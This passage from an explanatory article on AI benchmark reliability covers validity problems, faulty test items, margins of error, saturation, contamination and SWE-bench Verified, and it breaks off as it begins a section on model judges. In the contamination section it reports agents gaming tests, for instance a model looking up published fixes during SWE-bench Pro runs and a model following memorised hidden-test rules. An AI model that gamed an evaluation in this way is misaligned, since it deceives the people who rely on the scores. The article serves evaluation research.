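- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

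These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Neither limitation is likely to explain why so few papers used any statistics.

Convenient test items can give misleading scores. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle large numbers. The airline would make the same mistake if its testers used only round fares such as $300, when real customers pay $317.46 or the equivalent in yen.

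Another check on validity is to compare how different benchmarks rank the same models. Two tests of the same ability should produce similar rankings, and tests of different abilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Knowledge benchmarks often agreed with reasoning benchmarks as closely as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. Benchmarks labelled with the same safety concept, such as bias, often agreed only weakly. The scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or a language-model judge) was a better predictor of which benchmarks agreed than the ability they were supposed to measure.

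The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions such as which of two people, a man and a woman who go to the gym together, is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

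These patterns suggest a problem but don't prove one. Generally stronger models tend to do better at both knowledge and reasoning, which makes the rankings similar even if each test is sound. Desai and colleagues didn't correct for this. Bias benchmarks may also disagree because "bias" covers different problems.

### Faulty items in τ-bench

Benchmark items can also contain errors. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Some answer keys required the agent to make cancellations that the policy prohibited. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, or passenger details in the answer key that didn't match the database.

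The successor, τ²-bench, also has faults. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancels two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. They cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The agent failed the task because the answer key gave $1,628, which included reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original tasks and Princeton HAL's page for the 26 without known faults each list 13 agents. Averaging over the agents on each page gives:

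| | All 50 tasks | 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Highest accuracy | 59% | 83% |
| Average calibration (1 is best) | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Average outcome consistency (1 is best) | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Calibration improved because errors in the answer key make a good agent look overconfident. If the agent handles a request correctly and reports 95% confidence, but the key marks it wrong, the test records a confident mistake. Consistency didn't change on average, since an agent that fails a faulty task every time is perfectly consistent on it.

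Tasks were removed rather than repaired, so accuracy may have risen partly because the 26 that remain are easier.

Auditors don't fully agree on which tasks are faulty either. Kirgis and colleagues independently found 25: nine that conflicted with the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. Only 20 of these were among Cuadron and colleagues' 24, so five of the 26 "clean" tasks may be faulty. When Kirgis and colleagues removed their 25, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They checked each task by hand, but they had started by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises scores whether or not the tasks are faulty.

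Reading the items that strong models fail is still an efficient way to find errors. Islam and colleagues did this and also checked a random sample. But it misses items that accept wrong behaviour, because models pass those. *Veritas* (2026) reports 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench where the checks don't distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent does nothing. The same weakness let an idle agent pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

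### Margins of error

Even a perfect set of items is only a sample, and another sample would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. If the system passes a share *p* of *n* independent items, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and the 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × SE. For 500 items and a score of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the interval is 80% ± 3.5 points. Halving it would take 2,000 items. For the highest score on the 26 τ-bench tasks, 83%, the interval could be as wide as ±14 points, and the formula itself becomes unreliable with so few items.

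Items often come in related groups, or clusters, which widens the true margin. If the airline's testers write 50 refund cases and reword each one ten times, they have 500 items, but an assistant that misunderstands a case will probably fail all ten versions. If the ten results always agree, the test contains only 50 independent observations, and the margin is ±11 points instead of ±3.5. Miller gives a formula for the standard error that accounts for correlation within clusters. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was nearly twice the simple one.

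Repeated runs of one item form a cluster too. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs of the same item on a coding benchmark. At those values, the 500 results from running 100 items five times each are equivalent to about 104 to 149 independent observations.

To compare two systems, the tester should run both on the same items and look at the items where they differ. Suppose assistant A scores 80% on the 500 items and assistant B scores 83%. If the tester compares only the two totals, the difference is 3 ± 4.8 points, and B may be no better. But perhaps B passes 30 items that A fails, A passes 15 that B fails, and they agree on the other 455. With *b* and *c* for the two kinds of disagreement, the standard error of the difference is

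SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

which here is 1.3 points. The difference is now 3 ± 2.6 points, so B is probably better. If they had disagreed on 125 items instead, 70 in B's favour and 55 in A's, the margin would be ±4.4 and the result inconclusive. The comparison by item gains most when both systems find the same items hard, which Miller expects even of unrelated models.

Comparing more models produces more apparent differences by chance. Fifteen equally good models form 105 pairs, and about five of those pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% significance level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the item-by-item method to a single test of whether any of the models differ, and Neuhof and Benjamini apply a correction for multiple comparisons.

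*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) cites an analysis in which many published gaps between models were within the margin of error. These margins also don't cover every source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding test items doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompt, judge and temperature. An airline that tests one prompt on 10,000 items will know that prompt's score very precisely but will learn little about how other prompts would score.

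### What zero failures can prove

When a system passes every item, the standard error formula gives zero, which would mean complete certainty. Kaur gives a more sensible calculation for red-team tests that find no failures. At 95% confidence, *n* independent trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to roughly 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 trials.

A limit of 1% may be good enough for small, reversible mistakes. But suppose the assistant sometimes refunds a whole group booking when only one passenger cancels, at a cost of $20,000. With 10,000 chats a day, keeping the expected loss below $1,000 a day would require a failure rate below one in 200,000. The airline would need 600,000 trials without a failure to show this.

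The airline can get by with fewer trials if it tests only group bookings, where the failure can happen. If they make up 1% of chats, the same target allows one failure in 2,000 group bookings, and 6,000 group-booking trials without a failure would be enough. The airline could also make the refund tool block any payment above one passenger's fare unless staff approve it. An ordinary unit test can check that rule, and the loss would then no longer depend on how often the model makes the mistake.

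In some fields, no feasible amount of testing would show that a system is reliable enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, showing through trials alone that a system meets this target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe.

Running each of 30 refund cases ten times doesn't produce 300 independent trials. If every run succeeds, the airline has learnt a lot about those 30 cases but much less about a new customer's case.

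### Accuracy on these items or on items like them

"The assistant scores 80%" can mean that it gets 80% of the 500 items in a benchmark right, or that it would get 80% of all similar items right. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). The two can have very different margins of error.

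Agents A and B from the section on repeated runs show why. Agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks, and agent B solves every task 80% of the time. If each attempts 500 items ten times, the 95% intervals are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 80%, with no run-to-run error | 80% ± 1.1 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 80% ± 3.5 points | 80% ± 1.1 points |

More runs would narrow both of agent B's intervals but not the interval for agent A's generalized accuracy, because that uncertainty comes entirely from which items happened to be in the test. Real systems fall between these two cases. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching with 1,000 tasks and three runs of each, differences between tasks made up 85–92% of the variance. Unlimited further runs would therefore have narrowed the intervals by at most about 8%.

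Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other sciences. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a model answers an item correctly depends on the model's ability *a* and the item's difficulty *d*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

The method assumes that item difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution together with the models' abilities. Repeated runs help separate an item's difficulty from random variation between runs. If a model fails an item in all ten of ten runs, the item is hard for it, whereas five failures show that its answers vary from run to run.

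Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods on GPQA-Diamond, but with narrower intervals. Some pairs of AI models differed reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer couldn't count on the higher-scoring model doing better on new questions.

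The analysis also found differences in consistency that the average scores hid. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about a small table and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. They tended to get the same table problem right or wrong every time, but their answers to the same logic problem varied more. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings bore little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models.

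The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data. But no statistical model can make up for a poor choice of items. Miller describes the larger pool of questions as hypothetical and unseen, and benchmark designers rarely draw from such a pool at random. The airline, by contrast, can draw 500 requests at random from last month's chats. Generalized accuracy is then the share of last month's requests that the assistant would have handled correctly.

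### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks as saturated because the best model scored barely higher than the median one.

Near the top of the scale, a few items decide the order. Suppose one model passes 490 of 500 items and another passes 495. Even in the best case for the higher scorer, where it passed everything its rival did and five items more, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided in about one in 16 comparisons of equally good models. Faulty items also lower the highest score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors, that score might be only about 94%, and a higher one could be a sign of contamination, meaning that the model had seen the answer key.

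A model can saturate a benchmark and still make too many mistakes for some purposes. At 98% accuracy on requests like those the airline's customers send, its chatbot would make 200 mistakes in 10,000 chats. To see whether an update reduces them, the airline would need to test it on more items, or harder ones.

### Prompt, scaffold and computing budget

A benchmark score depends on how the test is set up as well as on the model. Desai and colleagues gave models instructions without worked examples, while HELM, a large public collection of benchmark results, included examples in its prompts. On ten benchmarks, models ranked similarly in the two sets of results, with an average correlation of 0.74 (1 means the same order). On four that required a written answer matching the key exactly, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because the models formatted their answers differently. But only three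 models appeared in both sets, so the exact figures mean little.

The scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which better scaffolds raised leading models' performance on SWE-bench by as much as 20%. They also cite researchers at Transluce who raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. The computer that runs the test can also cause failures. *Veritas* reports that the official solutions to 22 of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, failed the benchmark's own tests when run in a new environment.

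A system can also score higher simply because it is allowed to use more computing. A 2026 study of cyberattack tasks, which Kirgis and colleagues also cite, found that each tenfold increase in the number of tokens (text fragments) an agent could process added about the same number of points, up to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stops the agent earlier may underestimate what it could do for someone willing to pay for more computing.

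For the airline, a published score is likely to overstate performance, because it may come from a more elaborate scaffold and a larger budget than a refund chat would justify. The airline should therefore test each candidate model with its own prompt and tools, and within the time and money it will allow for each customer.

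## How far does benchmark contamination inflate scores?

Contamination, which is a model's exposure to test items or their answers before or during the test, can also inflate a published score. The amount varies widely. In a 2026 test of four openly available models, provably leaked items accounted for at most 1.5 points of the average score for two models, but up to 17 points for another.

### How test items reach a model

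Suppose the airline publishes the 500 refund cases it uses to test its assistant, with the correct refund amounts. Developers train language models on text from the public web, so the cases may end up in the next model's training data. A developer who filters out the published file may still miss a Spanish translation of one of the cases or a forum post that discusses it.

A developer can also train a model on near copies of the test items, such as thousands of new refund cases in the same style. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for training on the test items themselves. Training on near copies is harder to judge, because practice on similar cases may make a model better at handling real refund requests. The score misleads only if the improvement doesn't extend beyond the benchmark.

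LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes suspicious results from Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its public coding scores were close to those of the strongest models of the time, but on most of LatchBio's biology benchmarks it performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6. It also kept mentioning a "grader", even when there was none. The gap in scores alone is weak evidence, since a model can be better at coding than at biology.

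An agent with internet access can also find the answers during the test. Software-repair benchmarks are especially exposed because they use real faults whose fixes are already public. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI agent to read the records of Claude Opus 4.8 on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Its scores dropped sharply when the testers hid the programs' later history and restricted internet access. Jain's study comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool, and the 63% depends on the auditing agent's judgement. The model could also have solved some of those problems unaided, so 63% isn't the share of successes it would lose without access.

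### Exposure and its effect on the score

Exposure doesn't always raise a score. The model may have been able to solve the item anyway, or training may have left no usable trace of it. If a share *e* of the items is exposed, and the model's accuracy on those items is *p*₁ with exposure and would have been *p*₀ without it, then

inflation = *e* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Suppose a model has seen 250 of the airline's 500 cases and gets 90% of those right, when it would have got 80% right without having seen them. This inflates its overall score by 0.5 × 0.1, or five percentage points. Most detection methods estimate only *e*, the share of cases the model has seen. The gain on those cases is hard to measure because nobody has a copy of the same model that never saw them.

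Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, solved this problem by creating the exposure deliberately. Singh built 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four values to choose from. Nothing in a task reveals which value is right, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess. Singh then trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. This gave every task an exposed and an unexposed result, so differences in task difficulty could not explain the gap between them.

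| Model and type of task | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

All four gains are statistically reliable but far below the 75 points that perfect recall would have added. The training data included each answer in two formats, each repeated 32 times, yet the models still got most of the exposed tasks wrong. Proof that a model was trained on an item is therefore poor evidence of how much its score rose.

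Singh's figures can't be used to correct published scores. Models can often work out the answers on ordinary benchmarks, so exposure adds less there, while a real leak could add more if it includes full worked solutions. The gain was also three times as large for one model as for the other on the same database tasks.

### Looking for traces of exposure

Developers usually search the training data for long strings of words that also occur in the test, and remove the matches. Outsiders can rarely do this because few developers publish their training data. The search also misses paraphrases and translations. Singh cites 2023 work in which these got past the filters and still helped models overfit the benchmark. The search can also raise false alarms, when a test question quotes a well-known text that the model would have read anyway.

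Likelihood tests require the model's probabilities instead of its training data. A text that wasn't in the training data usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. One test, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the least probable words and treats a high average as a sign that the text was in the training data. But plain, predictable prose also gets a high average. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant can make this signal less reliable, and many commercial models return only text, without the probabilities the test needs.

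A variant with a firmer statistical basis uses the order of the items. If the order in a published file is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file has only a one in 100 chance of assigning the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles. The test detects only files that entered the training data in their original order.

Other tests need only the model's text output. In a multiple-choice test, the tester can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. Suppose a refund question shows $270, $320 and $0, and hides a fourth amount. If the hidden amount is $187.35 and the model writes exactly that, it has probably seen the question. If the hidden amount is $50, the model may only have guessed that someone would confuse the refund with the fee. The test also misses a model that has learned the right answer but not the wrong options. Testers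 can instead ask the model for the second half of a question, but the first half may be enough to guess the rest.

For software repairs, the tester might compare the model's repair with the original one. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, explain why this is unreliable. A good programmer may arrive at the same repair from the fault report, and a model that has memorised the idea may write it differently. They instead check whether a model has seen the program that contained the fault. They give it the beginning of code snippets that recur in that program, and count how often it supplies a rare next word that the beginning doesn't suggest. If a model supplies that word 10% of the time for programs it hasn't seen, then the chance of at least *k* hits in *n* independent attempts is

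*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* attempts from *n*. Six hits in 20 attempts give about 1.1%, which is good evidence of exposure. The attempts aren't fully independent, because snippets from one program resemble each other, so Wu and colleagues remove near duplicates.

### Comparing scores on old and new items

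A tester can also look for the effect directly by comparing a model's score on the original items with its score on items it can't have seen.

The easiest way to make new test items is to rewrite old ones, as GSM-Symbolic does with GSM8K problems. A lower score on the rewritten items suggests memorisation, but the rewriting may also have made them harder. A steady score doesn't rule out contamination. Exposure still added 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also changed the names and structure of the data.

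MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026), makes larger changes. It takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, and changes their requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These falls of 13.3 and 15.8 points are consistent with training aimed at the benchmark. But the changed tasks may also be harder, and we can't tell how much of the fall that explains without a model that certainly never trained on DeepSWE or anything like it.

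Researchers can instead write a new benchmark from scratch to match the old one. In the best-known example, GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote about a thousand school mathematics problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old ones, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. The comparison is only as good as the match in difficulty, and later models may train on the new problems once they are published. Chance can also hide a small effect. If a model scores about 80% on 500 old items and 500 new ones, the 95% margin of error on the difference is ±5 percentage points, so the comparison would often miss a smaller inflation.

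If benchmark items are dated, the tester can compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training data cutoff. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests memorisation. But newer items may be harder, developers don't always give an exact cutoff date, and a new item may closely resemble an old one.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its repair problems from 12 open-source Python programs. Hidden tests check that the fault is fixed and that everything else still works. Some of the tests and problem descriptions were flawed, so in 2024 software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500. Developers then used these 500, named SWE-bench Verified, to advertise almost every leading model.

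OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company abandoned the benchmark produced by the review it had organised. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

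Of the 138 problems, 82 (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 26 problems, the tests were too broad and checked for changes the description didn't mention. For example, one original fix addressed three separate bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

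If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could earn fairly would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. This limit is rough, because OpenAI describes the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and it didn't audit 362 of the benchmark's problems.

The signs of contamination came from the same problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the program, and the release notes list it under that version. If exposure explains all 31 successes, it raised the model's score by 6.2 points through these problems alone.

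OpenAI then looked for exposure systematically. It had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. One judge model looked for specific details in the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given them away. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published:

- GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one description, produced the exact condition that the original repair had added.
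- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the description and the repair, including line numbers.

These answers leave little doubt that all three models had trained on some of the problems. OpenAI doesn't say how many, and it doesn't estimate how much contamination raised any model's overall score.

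The flawed tests and the contamination are separate faults with opposite effects on scores. Tests that reject correct repairs lower the score of every model that solves the problems without having seen the answers, while contamination raises the scores of models that have seen them. The two faults are worse together than either is alone, because a model can meet an unstated requirement most easily by remembering it. On the faulty problems, a model's rank therefore depends partly on its exposure to the answers. Better tests would remove that advantage, but a model could still remember repairs to the sound problems.

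Some of the tests are also too lax. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used language models to write plausible but wrong repairs that passed the existing tests, and then wrote new tests to catch them. It strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 problems, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs by AI agents. The scores of the top five agents fell by 14.56 points on average. Some of the new tests may be too strict, but the fall has nothing to do with contamination. An evaluator who saw only the inflated scores could easily mistake the effect of lax tests for contamination.

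OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. It suggested SWE-bench Pro as an interim replacement because it found fewer and milder cases of exposure there, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. OpenAI's search covered only what models remembered, so it couldn't detect the look-ups that Jain later found on the same benchmark. Another reason to doubt SWE-bench Pro is that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on it but zero on DeepSWE, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, although DeepSWE's tasks are also harder.

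Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", but in October 2026 *TestJack* (2026) still called it the de facto standard for testing coding agents.

### How much the leaked repairs helped

Wu and colleagues tried to measure how much contamination inflates scores. They counted a problem as contaminated if the model had probably trained on the program and the program's code still contained the repair at the model's training cutoff. They first tested this method on three models with known training data. It separated contaminated from clean problems well and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the clean ones.

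Wu and colleagues then removed the contaminated problems from SWE-bench Verified and from Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages. On problems of medium difficulty, the success rates of the top ten systems fell by more than 20% in relative terms, so a system that had solved 50% would now solve less than 40%. The drop was 40% for systems from 2023 and 5% for those from 2025. They conclude that newer models depend less on memory.

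That is plausible, because a model that can solve most problems unaided has less to gain from having seen them. But the method checks only for the repaired code. GPT-5.2's training data seems to have included release notes that mention "edit_only", and such data can also include discussions of a repair that later disappeared from the program. If newer models were trained on more of this material, some problems counted as clean are contaminated, and 5% is too low. The problems left after filtering may also differ in difficulty from those removed, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

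### Whole test sets in base models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants and continue whatever text they receive. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE 5.5 Flash, from Baidu, wrote out the next questions in the test set, in order and with the right answers. In HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, it also reproduced the benchmark's misspelling "examble".

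The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched. By this rule, ERNIE 5.5 Flash leaked 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K. They then rescored each model on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong, and called the result an Anti-Hack score:

| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Average score | Anti-Hack score |
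|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3 preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE 5.5 Flash drops from first place to last under the new score. The leaks are real, but the new score is far too harsh as an estimate of ability because it gives no credit for leaked items, including any the model could have solved by itself. On GSM8K, the model's score falls from 91.21% to 17.21%. Dividing by the number of items in each group shows that it solved about 92% of the leaked problems and about 86% of the rest. If the two groups are equally hard and the rest really were unseen, exposure added about five points to its GSM8K score, much less than the 74-point drop. It may have added more, because a model can have trained on a problem without reproducing it in this test.

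The same harsh rule lowers the scores of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Hy3 preview by only 1.5 and 1.3 points. This is the best recent evidence that a base model can score well with little help from memorised test items, though it too covers only the leaks the contamination test could detect.

### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Later training can also expose a model to test material. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, grades agents with hidden tests. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes work by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), who found that in 23.3% of its attempts the model stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the original rule.

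*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro output apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in one. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included such rules in 34 of 66 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in 6. For a task that asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, the model listed the exact note range that the hidden test allowed each voice.

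An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules may be good guesses, since music teachers commonly set ranges for the four voices. The contradicted instructions are harder to dismiss. One task, on radioactivity in food, shows how such a memory could affect a result. The model considered an extra correction, rejected it because of an instruction that the task didn't contain, and submitted a value that the hidden test accepted. Nobody has measured how often this changed a fail to a pass. Even if it did so in all nine tasks of the repeat experiment, the inflation would be about 14 points, and it could be close to zero.

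### What the remedies cost

**Private items** keep the test out of training data. OpenAI points to GDPval, for which experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. The drawback is that outsiders can't inspect the items. Researchers found the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks because they could read them, and similar errors in a private test could go unnoticed for years. If a developer owns the private test, competitors also have to trust that the developer didn't train on it.

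An independent body can keep the test items private. NIST tests face-recognition software this way. Developers submit their programs, and NIST runs them on photographs the developers never see. This is harder with commercial language models because they usually run on the provider's own computers. The provider therefore receives the questions the first time anyone uses them, even if it doesn't receive the answers.

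Replacing benchmark questions regularly leaves less time for them to leak. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add recent questions, and some leaderboards flag results on tasks older than the model. But a drop from, say, 80% on the spring questions to 76% on the autumn ones may only mean that the autumn questions were harder. To compare two models fairly, evaluators have to run both on the same new questions, which is impossible once a provider has retired the older model.

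A program can generate new test items at almost no cost, and anyone can check the program if it is published. But it can vary only what its designers thought to vary, and a model developer can use it to produce unlimited training material. New items written by people can be more diverse but are expensive. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, which Epoch AI describes as written from scratch and never added to the public programs they concern. With so few tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of about ±9 points. MaxxBench's results suggest that original tasks may not stay uncontaminated for long after release.

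Benchmark designers who publish their files can protect them with a password or include a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to exclude the files from training data. Both measures leave the benchmark as open and comparable as before, but they depend on developers' cooperation, and a search for the string will miss any excerpt copied without it.

Cutting off internet access prevents agents from looking up solutions during the test, but makes the test less realistic, since programmers look things up all the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page describes a compromise: agents may use the internet but score zero on any run flagged for consulting a page that contains the solution. The score then depends on how well the benchmark's operators can distinguish such runs from legitimate internet use.

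The airline can avoid much of this contamination by drawing its test cases from its own recent chats and not publishing them, since it has little need to compare its results with anyone else's. It should check that its contract stops the model's provider from training on the test messages, and draw new cases every few months.

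## How does a language model grade another model's output?

A program can check the refund assistant's payments, but a person or a language model has to read the assistant's explanations to grade them. A language model used this way is called a judge. It receives the assistant's message, written criteria and any facts it needs, and returns a verdict.

### Why testers use judges

Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that an output shares with a reference answer. "Your ticket is refundable" and "Your ticket is not refundable" share almost every word, so a false answer can score very well. These measures can also give a low score to a true answer that uses different words.

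People can tell these sentences apart, but human grading is slow and expensive. Commey gives rough figures from earlier studies: people take days to grade 1,000 outputs and cost $1,000 or more, while a model judge takes hours and costs $10 to $50. If the airline runs 500 cases five times each before an update, it has 2,500 messages to grade, which would cost at least $2,500 with people and $25 to $125 with a model judge.

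### The parts of a judge

A judge has up to six parts. For the refund assistant, the airline might choose these:

| Part | The airline's choice |
|---|---|
| Model | A strong general-purpose model, fixed at one version so that scores stay comparable |
| Instructions | "Grade the assistant's final message on each criterion, using only the documents supplied" |
| Rubric | A short list of written criteria |
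| Reference | The policy text, the booking and the correct refund |
| Output format | For each criterion, a quotation from the message, a short reason, then "yes" or "no" |
| Rule for combining verdicts | A criterion counts as met if at least two of three runs give "yes", and the message passes if it meets them all |

Many judges are simpler. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt used to compare answers to scientific questions. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert, names four criteria ("relevance, accuracy, clarity, and appropriate use of citations"), shows the question and two answers without a reference answer, and asks for only "A" or "B".

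A model may grade more accurately when it gives reasons for its verdict. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings matched people's more closely when it had to explain them. The reasons also help a person check the model's grading.

### Which design suits which task

| Design | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score one output | Following one system over time | Can miss small differences, and scores may shift with a new judge model |
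| Choose between two outputs | Picking one of two prompts or models | The better output may still be bad |
| Compare with a reference answer | Questions with a known answer | Someone has to supply the answers |
| Tick off yes-or-no criteria | Long answers with several required elements | Misses whatever is not on the list |
| Read an agent's whole transcript | Conduct, such as checking identity before revealing a booking | Long records, in which serious violations may be rare |

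Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed the first three in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They note that choosing between two outputs scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark, uses checklists on a large scale. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes it as 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians. A reply gains points for meeting some criteria and loses points for meeting others.

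A model that grades a conversation needs to see all of it. When Zheng and colleagues put the two turns of a conversation into separate prompts, the judge had trouble finding the assistant's earlier reply. Putting the whole conversation in one prompt and asking the judge about the second turn greatly reduced the problem.

In *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a collection of advice from practitioners, Shahul E.S. recommends pass-or-fail verdicts when acceptable and unacceptable outputs are clearly distinct, and ranking when quality is subjective. The airline could therefore use a checklist to test whether an explanation is right, and compare outputs from two prompts to decide which prompt gives a friendlier tone.

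### A rubric for the refund assistant

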